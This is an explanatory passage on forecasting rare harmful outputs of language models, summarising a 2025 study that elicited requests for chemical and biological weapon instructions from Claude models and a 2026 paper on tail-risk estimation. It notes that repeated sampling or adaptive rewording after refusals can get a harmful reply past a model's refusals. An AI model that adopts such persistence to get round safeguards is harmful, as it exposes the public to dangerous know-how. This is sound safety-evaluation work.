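A sample with no harmful replies can still provide some information about risk. A model's replies vary, so a request that it refuses 999 times may succeed on the thousandth attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the chance that each request produces the harmful behaviour, called its elicitation probability. It then uses the highest of these chances in a small test to forecast the highest chance among many more requests.

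Write Q(n) for the chance that only one request in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the worst flood in a century, suggests that −log Q(n) often shrinks by a constant factor each time n is multiplied by ten. Suppose that factor is 0.7, and that a test of 1,000 requests gives the first two rows below. The last two rows are the forecast:

| One request in | −log Q | Chance of a harmful reply |
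|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 7 | 0.09% |
| 10,000 | 4.9 | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 3% |

The model would probably have refused every request in the test, but the most effective of 100,000 requests is forecast to get a harmful answer about 3% of the time. Someone who found that request and sent it 50 times would probably get at least one harmful answer.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the raw versions of both. For each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, they had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making it. They then fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small subset of these requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest chance among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, forecasts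 of the highest chance were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

With a margin of error of a factor of ten, a forecast of 3% would be compatible with anything from 0.3% to 30%. But a test that only counts harmful replies would have given a rate of zero, so even a rough forecast is an improvement. The line is also fitted to only ten requests, so one unusual request can change the forecast a lot.

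A newer paper, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), makes it cheaper to estimate the risk of each request and applies the same kind of statistics. If a share s of requests is riskier than some threshold, the chance of meeting at least one among n requests is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

If s is 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one occurrence is about 1% after 100 requests and 63% after 10,000. The paper tests its forecasts on 7,725 requests, which are 25 wordings of each of 309 originals. It uses 30% of the requests to forecast the risk in the rest.

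Both papers assume that deployment requests come from the same distribution as test requests. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and limit their misuse forecasts to attackers who don't adapt to the model's answers. An attacker who rewrites the request after each refusal is no longer drawing from that distribution and may find a dangerous wording far sooner than forecast. Beta tests can help match the test requests to those a new model's users ordinarily make, but, as Jones and colleagues note, they don't account for changes over time.
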